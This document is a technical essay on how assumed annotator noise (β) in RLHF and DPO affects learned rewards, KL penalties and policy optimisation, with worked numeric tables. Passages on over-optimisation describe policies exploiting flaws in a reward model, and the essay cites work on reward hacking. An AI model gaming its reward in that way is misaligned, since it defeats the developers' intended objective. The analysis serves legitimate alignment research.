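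The judge must score the annotator's choice as well as the situation, because someone with statistical training may answer the Linda problem correctly, and that label is especially valuable. When Horter and colleagues set β from the question alone, accuracy on BRU was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β.

The method works only where the judge can tell which answer is biased. On the 21 CogBias biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. The gain was at most one point on the four biases where the judge was right less than 55% of the time. A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. Suppose there are three biased labels for each correct one, and the judge keeps one answer's labels and discards the other's. If the judge is right with probability q, the expected ratio of correct to biased labels kept is q to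 3(1 − q), so correct labels outnumber biased ones only if q is above 75%. With five biased labels for each correct one, q would have to be above 83%.

The results for individual biases suggest that the judge's accuracy matters a great deal. Horter and colleagues describe the method as relatively insensitive to judge errors, because the β values still helped more than they harmed when added noise reduced the judge's accuracy to 57%. That test is a weaker guide than the results for individual biases. It compared average differences in β on the judge's right and wrong decisions without counting how often each occurred, and the researchers did not retrain a model with the noisier scores.

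The method also needs examples with known answers, which few preference datasets have. Horter and colleagues used 20 such examples for each CogBias bias to find where the judge was systematically backwards, and then reversed its scores there. They also used a validation set with known answers to choose k and θ. On questions about values, a judge may mistake an unpopular opinion for a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

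### Lowering β or weighting the loss

Horter and colleagues describe a lower β as giving a label less weight, which is true when the reward model scores the two answers about equally but can be false when it already scores the chosen answer higher.

Let Δ be the reward model's current gap in favour of the chosen answer. The slope of the training loss shows how hard the label pushes the gap upwards:

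push = β / (1 + exp(βΔ))

A low β makes the push smaller through the factor in front, but through the exponential it makes the push fade more slowly as the gap grows. Multiplying the loss by a weight of 0.25 changes only the factor in front. The table also includes a tremble, which treats the label as random with probability 75%.

| Current gap Δ | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 1, loss weighted by 0.25 | β = 1, 75% tremble |
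|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.183 | 0.246 | 0.012 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.094 | 0.030 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.067 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

*How hard one label pushes the reward gap towards the chosen answer.*

The three adjustments are identical at a gap of zero but very different elsewhere. Above a gap of about 2.3, a label with β = 0.25 produces a larger gradient than an ordinary label with β = 1. At a gap of 4, its gradient is nearly four times as large.

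Setting β = 0.25 is correct if the annotator really is that noisy. They would pick the better answer only 73% of the time at a reward gap of 4, so their choice is still evidence that the gap may be larger, and their frequent mistakes on similar pairs will push the estimate back down. A low β is a poor way to handle a label that may contain no information. Weighting the loss or adding a tremble suits that case better, and a tremble also limits the damage when the label contradicts a confident reward model.

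The distinction hardly matters for most of Horter and colleagues' labels, because their formula gives a β close to 0 or 1. At a judge score of 0.6, β is 0.0025, and the label has almost no effect at any realistic gap. The distinction matters more for intermediate values of β, such as those a joint fit might give to less reliable annotators.

The difference between giving labels less weight and lowering β matters most when a developer distrusts a whole category of prompts. Suppose annotators prefer one answer to another three times out of four. With β = 1, the best-fitting reward gap between the answers is 1.1. Weighting all four labels by 0.25 leaves the gap at 1.1, though other evidence can shift it more easily. Setting β to 0.25 for all four raises the gap to 4.4, so a developer who lowers β because the labels seem untrustworthy would make the learned preference four times as strong.

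## What a wrong noise level does to the learned reward

Assuming too low a β for a whole dataset makes every learned preference too strong. Call the annotators' true value β and the developer's assumed value b. With enough labels, training makes the predicted choice probabilities match the real ones, so for every pair

b · (learned gap) = β · (true gap)

The learned reward is therefore the true reward times β/b, plus a constant that has no effect on choices. If the developer assumes b = 1, every gap between two answers' rewards comes out twice as large as it should when the annotators have β = 2, and half as large when they have β = 0.5. The ranking of the answers and the ratio between any two gaps stay the same.

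*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) proves an equivalent result for the usual case of b = 1. In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons between numbers from −10 to 10, a small neural network closely recovered the annotator's preferences, which had two peaks.

A developer who needs the true scale can estimate β and divide by it, but any error in the estimate carries over to the rewards. If the estimate is 10% too high, for example, every reward gap comes out about 9% too small. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes a method that first uses people's choices to estimate β times their costs, then attaches payments to the options to estimate β itself. The paper's error bound includes a term proportional to the relative error in β.

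### Which errors preserve the ranking

The β/b rule also holds when people reveal their preferences through sequences of actions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study a learner that infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming that in each situation, or state, the person picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q). Q is the total reward expected from taking that action and then acting optimally, with later rewards discounted.

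Skalse and Abate call this model robust to an error if the learner still learns a reward function equivalent to the true one. They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

By the stronger standard, the model is robust to any wrong positive value of β, but to no other error. Multiplying every reward by β/b also multiplies every Q by β/b, which exactly offsets the error in β. The true β can depend on the person's reward function, but it must be the same in every state.

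The weaker standard tolerates many more errors. The person can err in any pattern, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen and the best actions are always the most likely. A learner that assumes people never err is not robust to any error by either standard.

These theorems assume unlimited data and a learner that can choose any reward function. They also assume the learner knows how actions change the state and how much the person discounts later rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank policies the same way, to 1. A wrong β gives a distance of 0 between the learned and true rewards, but for some reward functions even a tiny error in the discount rate can give a distance of about 0.5.

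The link between noise and scale also holds outside the logit model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers any model in which choice probabilities change continuously with the rewards. Suppose multiplying all the rewards by a positive number never changed these probabilities. We could then shrink any reward function towards zero without affecting them, so by continuity people would choose as if every reward were zero. Any continuous model in which rewards affect choices must therefore be sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

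### Different noise in different subjects

The stronger guarantee fails when β varies, and the lottery experiments suggest that β often does. Suppose annotators choose with β = 2 when comparing answers about cooking and β = 0.5 when comparing answers about tax law, while the developer assumes β = 1 for both.

| Subject | True β | True gain from an update | Learned gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 2 | 1 | 2 |
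| Tax law | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

*Two possible updates to a language model, each of which improves answers in one subject.*

If users ask about both subjects equally often and the developer can release only one update, the learned reward ranks the cooking update higher, although the tax update is worth twice as much. The learned reward overvalues cooking relative to tax law by a factor of four, the ratio of the two β values. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't correct this error, and neither does changing the assumed β, which rescales both subjects by the same amount.

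Within each subject, the reward model still ranks the answers correctly. A policy that gives the best available answer to every question is still optimal, as Skalse and Abate's weaker standard requires. The error matters only when the policy must trade off answer quality in one subject against quality in the other, for instance because of a limited budget or the KL penalty in RLHF.

The developer could check for this problem by asking people which of the two updates they prefer. That comparison puts both subjects on the same scale, if people can judge the trade-off.

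### Pooling people with different noise

Now suppose that annotators with β = 2 and annotators with β = 0.5 label the same pairs, with each group giving half of the labels. The developer fits one reward model with β = 1 without recording who gave each label.

| True gap | Accuracy at β = 2 | Accuracy at β = 0.5 | Pooled accuracy | Learned gap | Learned gap per unit of true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
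| 1 | 88% | 62% | 75% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 98% | 73% | 86% | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 82% | 91% | 2.28 | 0.76 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 88% | 94% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

*Gaps learned from each pair separately, with unlimited labels.*

Large gaps between rewards shrink relative to small ones, so no single factor can convert the learned reward back to the true one. Golman found the same effect when fitting a single β to a mixed group, but here β is fixed and the error appears in the learned reward.

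The compression can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one policy improves half of a model's answers by 3 and leaves the rest unchanged, for an average gain of 1.5. A second policy improves every answer by 1.2. If the reward model learned each gain from a direct comparison with the original answer, it would give the first policy an average gain of 1.14 and the second 1.27, so the worse policy would score higher.

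The learned gaps also don't add up. Suppose three answers, X, Y and Z, have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The learned gap is 1.1 from X to Y and 1.8 from Y to Z, a total of 2.9, but comparing X with Z directly gives 2.3. No reward function can fit all three gaps, so Z's score depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If X scores 0, Z scores 2.9 when annotators compare it only with Y, 2.3 when they compare it only with X, and 2.6 when they compare all three pairs equally often.

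The learned reward can therefore even rank individual answers in the wrong order. If annotators compared Z only with Y, Z would score 2.9. An answer worth 4 that they compared only with X would score 2.8 and so rank below Z. No number of additional labels would correct this error, but using a separate β for each of the two groups would, if the developer knew which group each label came from.

Pooling labels from people with different tastes causes a different problem. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated one annotator who liked iced coffee and another who liked hot coffee, then trained a model on their combined labels as if they came from one person. The model learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator liked. In a similar experiment with text, one simulated annotator liked short sentences and the other liked long ones, and the trained model wrote many medium-length sentences.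 When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers' tastes without knowing who gave each label, but the same approach failed in the text experiment.

When people's preferences contain a cycle, the reward model can rank the wrong group of answers higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers in two groups. The log-odds of people's choices favour one group on average, but the best-fitting reward model gives the other group the higher average reward.

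### Small samples and priors

With limited data, learners often combine the labels with a preference for small reward values, using either a prior (an initial belief about which rewards are likely) or regularisation, which penalises large values during training. The assumed β then affects both the scale of the learned reward and the number of labels needed to outweigh this preference.

Suppose answer P won three of its four comparisons with a reference answer, while answer Q won 240 of 400. The prior treats each answer's reward gap from the reference as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner picks the most probable gap given the labels and the prior.

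| Assumed β | P, no prior | Q, no prior | P, with prior | Q, with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.39 | 1.62 | 0.24 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

*Learned gap between each answer and the reference.*

Without the prior, changing the assumed β only rescales the two gaps, and P always scores higher. With the prior, Q scores higher when the assumed β is 0.25. If annotators are that noisy, three wins out of four are weak evidence, and the prior keeps P's gap close to zero. The prior affects Q much less because the learner has 100 times as many labels for Q as for P. A wrong β can therefore change the ranking even when all annotators are equally noisy.

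The prior matters less as labels accumulate, but its effect can take many labels to fade when the assumed β is low. If P had won 300 of 400 comparisons, an assumed β of 0.25 would still give a reward gap of only 3.65, compared with 4.39 without the prior.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar interaction in small grid worlds. The researchers simulated demonstrators with four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, and trained their method on each demonstrator, assuming each of the four values in turn. The effect on the learned action probabilities depended on both the error in the assumed β and the amount of data.

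Noisier annotators also increase the number of labels needed, even if the developer knows β exactly. For two nearly tied answers, the standard error of the estimated reward gap is about 2/(β√n), where n is the number of labels. A standard error of 0.1 requires 400 labels at β = 1 but 6,400 at β = 0.25. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which simulated noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels still appeared, though the fit was slightly less tight. The paper's theory predicts this trend under noise only when there are more comparisons.

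### When the reward cannot be rescaled

An error in β that is the same for every choice preserves the ranking only if the learner can compensate by rescaling the whole reward function. A known reward can prevent this rescaling. Suppose someone with β = 1 chooses between a goal worth 3 and a waypoint worth 1, and the learner knows only the waypoint's value. A learner that assumes β = 0.5 doubles the gap between the two rewards from 2 to 4 and concludes that the goal is worth 5.

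That mistake can lead to a bad decision. If a risky route reaches the goal a quarter of the time and otherwise earns nothing, its average value is 0.75, less than the waypoint's. But the learner values the route at 1.25 and takes it. Rescaling is also impossible when the overall size of the reward function is fixed, as it was in Ghosal and colleagues' grid world. Overestimating β did more harm there than underestimating it.

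Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study errors of any kind in the model of human behaviour, including a wrong β. They measure the resulting error in the reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters, so an inferred reward that is wrong only in scale still counts as wrong.

Hong and colleagues prove in their first theorem that when actions can vary continuously, for any dataset there is a person whose behaviour is almost exactly what the model predicts, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The proof gives this person narrow spikes of extra probability at exactly the actions in the dataset. The spikes barely change the person's overall behaviour, but they affect every action that the learner sees. Hong and colleagues think the spikes are unlikely to match the dataset this way in practice.

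Their second theorem rules out these spikes by assuming that the log-probability of every action curves downwards by at least c as the reward parameters vary. The expected squared error is then at most

(2/c) · (average KL divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's)

How large an error a wrong β causes depends heavily on the measure used. Suppose the true gap and the true β are both 1, and the learner assumes β = 0.5. It learns a gap of 2, for a squared error of 1. The KL divergence is about 0.026 and c is about 0.049 for gaps between 1 and 2, so the theorem's upper bound on the squared error is 1.07. The squared error is close to that bound, even though the error is zero by Skalse and Abate's measure.

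Skalse and Abate criticise squared distance for another reason. A very small reward function and its negative are close together, but they rank all policies in opposite orders. Squared distance is more useful when something fixes the scale of the reward, and their measure when only the ranking matters.

Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than their first theorem. In grid worlds with an unknown reward at the goal and a reward of 1 at a waypoint, they simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip or gave too little weight to later rewards. Small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred goal reward.

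They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft, and inferred the position of the landing pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The inferred position improved as the researchers made their model of the players more accurate. None of these experiments varied β alone.

Skalse and Abate prove that a tiny error in the discount rate can be serious. Their proof seems to conflict with the results on discounting because it allows every possible reward function, whereas Hong and colleagues' learner had only one unknown number to infer. The possible functions include ones with huge bonuses for entering a state and matching penalties for leaving it. These bonuses and penalties cancel at the correct discount rate, but a slightly different rate leaves a remainder that can outweigh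 the rewards that matter.

Skalse and Abate also prove that for some reward functions, a tiny change in someone's choice probabilities can almost completely reverse the learned ranking. With two options, if someone picks the better one 50.1% of the time, an error of 0.2 percentage points is enough to reverse the learned preference. This mistake matters little if β is moderate, because the options must then be almost equally good. It could matter a lot if the person is very noisy, because one option could then be much better even though they pick it only 50.1% of the time.

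### When noise provides information

A learner that models people's errors correctly can learn more from noisy choices than from perfect ones, which is why Barnett and colleagues' rule does not always ask the most reliable annotator. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that the difference can be extreme. When every candidate reward function prefers the same one of two options, but by a different amount, the learner cannot tell from perfectly rational choices which candidate is correct, but it can from enough logit choices with a known β.

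*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who are still learning a task. If we know only that a person's average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks to zero over time, we can in general identify their preferred action in each state but not how they rank the others. Under the logit model, we can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the person visits each state.

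Noisy choices give extra information about the size of the reward gap between options, and a wrong β distorts the learner's estimate of that size. Suppose the gap is either 1 or 2, and the person has β = 1. They pick the better option 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88% if it is 2. A learner that assumes β = 2 predicts 88% and 98% instead. If the true gap is 2, the learner infers from the 88% rate that the gap is 1, and more data only increases its confidence in that estimate. Skalse and Abate's theorem still holds here, because both gaps rank the options the same way.

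Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments, with 64 candidate reward functions in each. When the learner had a correct model of the person and observed 30 actions, seven of the eight could be more informative about the reward than perfect rationality, depending on their strength. Logit noise with β = 10 was the third most informative.

In a driving simulation, the learner inferred more about a driver's reward function when the driver planned less far ahead. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four candidate reward functions, so the learner could hardly tell the functions apart. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes tried to overtake, depending on how much they valued speed, and observing this driver removed about half of the learner's uncertainty.

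However, these benefits depend on knowing how people err. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated systematically irrational people as noisy but otherwise rational, with β = 10, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The learner infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

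This does not contradict the robustness theorems. There are often states in which a short-sighted person chooses a worse action most of the time, which violates even the weaker standard's condition.

A learner given the right kind of irrationality but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed logit noise. Even modeling the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a steep discount rate for someone who actually looked only a few steps ahead, was better than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. The choosers were all simulated, so the results don't show how easily a researcher could identify the right kind of irrationality in real annotators.

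## What a wrong noise level does when a policy is optimised

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still produce the wrong policy, because the balance between reward and KL penalty in RLHF depends on the size of the model's scores. If annotators choose with rationality parameter β and the developer assumes b, the learned reward is β/b times the true one, which has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty by β/b. The penalty is then too weak if b is less than β and too strong if b is greater.

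### Reward scale and the KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives answer y, and π(y) the probability under the new policy. RLHF looks for the π that maximises

Σ π(y) · r(y) − κ · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

To find it, define a candidate policy

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/κ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = κ log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + κ log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, π₀ cancels and what remains is

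κ log Z − κ · (KL divergence of π from π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

The reward and κ appear in π\* only as the ratio r/κ, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving κ. A developer who sets κ and assumes b is in effect optimising the true reward with a coefficient of κ · b/β.

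Suppose the starting policy gives two answers equally often, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Suppose also that κ = 0.5 and the annotators' true β is 1.

| Assumed β | Learned gap | Better answer's share | KL divergence (nats) | True reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 98% | 0.60 | 0.68 |

*Optimal policy for κ = 0.5 under three assumptions about the annotators.*

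With the doubled scale, the policy gives the better answer more often. The only problem is that it has moved further from the starting policy than the developer intended, which does no harm if the reward model is right about everything.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers exploits a flaw in the reward model and so scores 3 points above all the others. With κ = 0.5, the trained policy gives such answers 29% of the time. If every score doubles, it gives them 99% of the time, and if every score halves, only 2%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* likewise argues, about disagreement between annotators, that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large once a weakly penalised policy optimises against it.

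Trying several values of κ corrects for a global scale error, but reusing a κ that worked before is risky. If a new group of annotators is twice as consistent as the old one and the developer still assumes b = 1, the learned rewards double and the old κ is half as strong relative to them.

### Which procedures depend on the scale

Not every way of using a reward model is sensitive to its scale.

| Procedure | Does a global scale error change the result? |
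|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | No |
| Maximising reward within a fixed KL budget | No |
| Maximising reward minus a KL penalty with fixed κ | Yes |
| Normalising rewards within a group of answers | Largely no, but the KL term needs separate treatment |
| Adding several reward models together | Yes, unless all have the same error |
| Comparing a score with a fixed threshold | Yes |

Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, uses only the order of the scores. The divergence from the starting policy depends only on n. By the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, it is about 1.8 nats for n = 16.

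Under a KL budget, the policy maximises reward within a fixed limit on divergence. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that budgets and penalties lead to the same set of policies. Any policy optimal under a penalty is also optimal under a budget equal to its own divergence. A developer who is unsure of β can therefore avoid the problem by fixing the divergence and letting κ adjust.

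*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys methods including group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses group normalisation. The policy generates several answers to a prompt. The developer subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 therefore give the same training signal as scores of 2, 4 and 6.

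If the KL penalty is a separate term in the training loss, its strength relative to the normalised scores no longer depends on β. If the developer subtracts the penalty from each score before normalising, the reward's scale matters again, because the penalty and the reward must then be in the same units.

Normalising each prompt separately would also correct the distortion between subjects that arises when annotators are more reliable about cooking than about tax law. But it removes real differences in importance. A prompt whose answers range from harmless to dangerous gets the same spread of training signal as one whose answers differ only slightly in tone. When all the answers have nearly the same reward, dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns small errors in the reward model into a full-sized signal.

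Adding reward models together is riskier. Suppose a developer fits one model to judgments of helpfulness, where annotators have β = 2, and another to judgments of safety, where they have β = 0.5, and assumes b = 1 for both. One answer is truly more helpful than another by 1 but less safe by 1.5, so it is worse overall by 0.5. The learned differences are 2 and 0.75, so the sum favours the less safe answer by 1.25. No value of κ fixes this, so the developer has to correct the ratio of the two scales.

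A wrong reward scale also makes fixed thresholds fail, in a simpler way. If a system releases an answer only when it scores at least 1 above a reference, doubling the reward scale lets through answers whose true advantage is as small as 0.5.

### Direct preference optimisation merges noise and κ

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy without a separate reward model, uses the formula for the optimal policy in reverse, treating κ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward of answer y. The term κ log Z is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels. Let h be how much training has raised the log-odds of giving answer A rather than answer B. The probability that an annotator prefers A is then

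1 / (1 + exp(−βκh))

The annotators' β and the developer's κ appear only as a product, c. Most papers write c as β and describe it as the strength of the KL penalty, because they assume the annotators' noise has a scale of 1. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) keeps the two apart and points out that the comparisons identify only their product.

A developer who sets c = 0.1 may think κ is 0.1. But the penalty on the true reward is 0.025 if the annotators have β = 4, and 0.4 if they have β = 0.25. The developer cannot tell from the data which is true.

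*SP^2DPO (2026)* objects that a single coefficient for the whole dataset treats critical safety violations and minor matters of style as equally noisy. Suppose annotators have β = 2 on safety and β = 0.5 on style, and the developer wants κ = 0.1 for both. The right coefficients are 0.2 for safety and 0.05 for style. With c = 0.1 for both, the fully trained policy moves twice as far as it should on safety and half as far as it should on style.

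The literature is confusing about what a smaller coefficient does. By the KL interpretation, it lets the policy move further from its starting point. *SP^2DPO* describes the opposite, softer updates and a policy that stays closer. Both can be right, at different stages of training. Each label pushes h upwards with strength

c / (1 + exp(ch))

A small coefficient c makes learning slow at the start, when h is 0 and the push is c/2. It also makes the final change large, because at the optimum h equals the log-odds of the annotators' choices divided by c. With c = 0.1, a 73% preference would eventually multiply the odds of the preferred answer by about 22,000, though training usually stops long before that.

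Kruzhilov measured the combined effect on a language model with 4 billion parameters, using plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. With c = 0.0005 the policy hardly moved. Divergence peaked at 0.83 nats per token with c = 0.002 and fell to 0.54 with c = 0.01. A simple model reproduces this rise and fall by assuming that training stops once the push falls below a small tolerance. If the tolerance is about 0.0006, training never starts when c is below 0.0012. Kruzhilov estimated the tolerance from the same runs, so the agreement describes the results more than it tests the model. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW largely hide the slowdown at the usual settings of 0.01 to 0.2.

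The training loss doesn't help choose c, because it depends only on the product ch. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose divergence from the starting policy differed several-fold.

In *GAW-PO (2026)*, standard DPO did best on average across benchmarks when the coefficient c was near 0.02, and much worse when it was smaller. At the same learning rate, a version that weights individual tokens kept improving as c fell to 0.002, the lowest value tested. The best coefficient therefore depends on the training method as well as the annotators, so it can't serve as an estimate of β.

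### When labels nearly always agree

If annotators always prefer one answer to another, a bigger reward gap always fits their choices a little better, so the fitted gap goes to infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then never gives the rejected answer, whatever the value of κ. The penalty therefore has no effect where the labels are most one-sided.

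Unanimous labels are common in small samples, even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three independent labels will all favour it 51% of the time. Many datasets have only one label per comparison, which is always unanimous. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that many prominent projects also replace split votes with the majority's choice before training. This makes a 60–40 split look unanimous and discards the information about noise.

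No choice of β fixes this, since infinity divided by any positive number is still infinity. Assuming that some labels are wrong can fix it. Kruzhilov lists a variant called cDPO that counts each label as, say, 90% for the chosen answer and 10% for the other. The loss is then lowest when the predicted preference is 90%, which happens at h = 2.2/c.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest a different method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability, rather than the log-odds, that people prefer the policy's answers. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward stays bounded. For each label, IPO pulls h towards 1/(2κ) in favour of the chosen answer.

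| Share of labels for answer A | A's share of the policy, DPO | A's share of the policy, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 88% | 61% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 69% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 73% |
| 100% | 100% | 73% |

*Fully trained policies for two answers that start out equally likely, with a coefficient of 0.5.*

IPO still depends on how noisy the annotators are. If their β falls from 1 to 0.5, the share of labels favouring an answer whose reward is higher by 1 falls from 73% to 62%, and IPO changes the policy's log-odds only about half as much. IPO does prevent that change from growing without limit as the share approaches 100%.

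In principle, RLHF with a separate reward model has the same problem as DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is smaller in practice because the reward model underfits. Developers regularise it, so it never reaches the infinite reward gaps that would best fit unanimous labels. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation (2024)* builds on this by training a policy to match the scores of one or more explicit reward models. This avoided DPO's degenerate solutions and gave modest but consistent improvements even on unbiased data. RLHF therefore works partly because the reward model fits the labels imperfectly, which is a problem for reading the learned gaps as measurements of preference.

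*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling (2023)* argues that IPO's regularisation is also incomplete. Both IPO and DPO control only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a comparison. A policy that gives those answers 88% and 12% of the time has the same loss as one that gives them 8.8% and 1.2% of the time and spends the other 90% on answers no annotator has seen. Raheja and Pochhi make the related point that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at its optimum, not during training.

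*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning (2024)* criticises DPO at the opposite extreme. When labels split almost evenly, DPO barely changes the policy, which the paper calls underfitting. Whether this is a fault depends on why the labels split. If people are indifferent, leaving the policy alone is correct. If their choices are very noisy, a 52–48 split could hide a large difference in reward. With β = 0.05, it corresponds to a gap of 1.6.

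### Noise and over-optimisation

As a policy moves away from its starting point, its true reward typically rises and then levels off or falls, because it increasingly exploits the reward model's errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* works out how much movement a given number of labels can support. In its model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

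σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the logarithm is 8.7. The limit is then about 4.2σ, and a budget above 8.7 nats cannot raise it. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.7 nats to the useful budget and 0.16σ to the limit.

This limit is the same for noisy and perfect labels. Noise affects only the matching guarantee of how much a good policy can achieve, through a constant that depends on the temperature T divided by σ. The guarantee is of little use for estimating how much reward is lost to noise with a realistic number of comparisons. If T equals σ, the proof's bound on that loss drops below one standard deviation only after about 10⁷⁰ comparisons.

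In the experiments, a large reward model stood in for the annotators, and smaller models learned from its choices. With simulated noise, the best true reward still grew roughly with √(log M), although log M fitted slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. The pattern held both for best-of-n and for a policy proportional to the starting policy times an exponential of the learned reward. However, β was 1 in both the noisy labels and the reward models, so the experiments show only what noise does when the developer has the right value.

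The result is still relevant to scale errors. If the labels support about 9 nats of divergence, a developer who unknowingly doubles the reward scale at a fixed κ may train the policy past that limit, and the extra divergence comes from exploiting the reward model.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* includes a wrong noise level as a side effect of making the annotators noisier. In its grid environment, an agent should water tomatoes, but the faulty hand-written reward treats them all as watered whenever the agent visits a sprinkler. The method adds a learned correction to that reward. When the researchers doubled the annotators' temperature, the learner still assumed a temperature of 1, so the assumed β was twice the true one. The method performed worse after this change.

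This learner cannot freely rescale its whole reward function, because the hand-written part has a fixed size. With β overestimated by a factor of two, the total reward that best fits the labels is half the true one. The correction then has to shrink the parts that were already right as well as fix the sprinkler, but the training loss penalises it for changing comparisons that the original reward ranked correctly. The drop in performance could come from the noise, from the overestimated β or from both. Repeating the experiment at the doubled temperature with the correct β would separate the two effects.

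### When less noise makes the average worse

Gölz and colleagues study people who differ in what they want. Each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and everyone follows the logit model with the same β. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the method delivers half the best achievable average utility.

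For any method that gets one comparison per person, they prove that with many possible answers the distortion is at least

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

Without a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this.

| β | Any method, at least | RLHF without a KL constraint, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

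*Bounds on distortion with unlimited data.*

The worst case gets worse as people become less noisy. Suppose β = 10 and 4.8% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer, while everyone else gets 0 from it and 0.01 from each of the other answers. The minority almost always votes for the special answer, and the majority votes against it only slightly more than half the time. Every comparison splits 50–50, so the special answer can't be identified from the votes, although its average utility is five times as high as any other's. With β = 1, the minority's votes would be noisier and a tie would need a smaller minority, so the special answer would be only 8% better on average.

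When β is low, the probability of a vote is nearly proportional to how much the person cares, so vote shares track average utility. But when β is high, a strong preference and a moderate one produce the same vote. For a similar reason, anonymous votes in Shirali and colleagues' examples favour an answer with a lower average reward. Gölz and colleagues limit the damage when utilities are bounded. None of this is a reason to add noise to labels, because flipping votes at random adds no information about how much anyone cares.

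A KL constraint can make RLHF much worse, with distortion that grows exponentially in β. Again let β = 10, and suppose there are three answers. Most people value the first at 0.1, the second at 0 and the third at 1, but one person in 3,000 values the second at 1 and the others at 0. If the third answer appears in comparisons 10,000 times as often as each of the others, the scores of the first two depend almost entirely on comparisons with the third, which they nearly always lose. The few people who prefer the second answer then give it a slightly better record than the first. If the starting policy almost never gives the third answer, the KL constraint prevents RLHF from choosing it. RLHF chooses the second answer instead, although the first is worth about 300 times as much on average.

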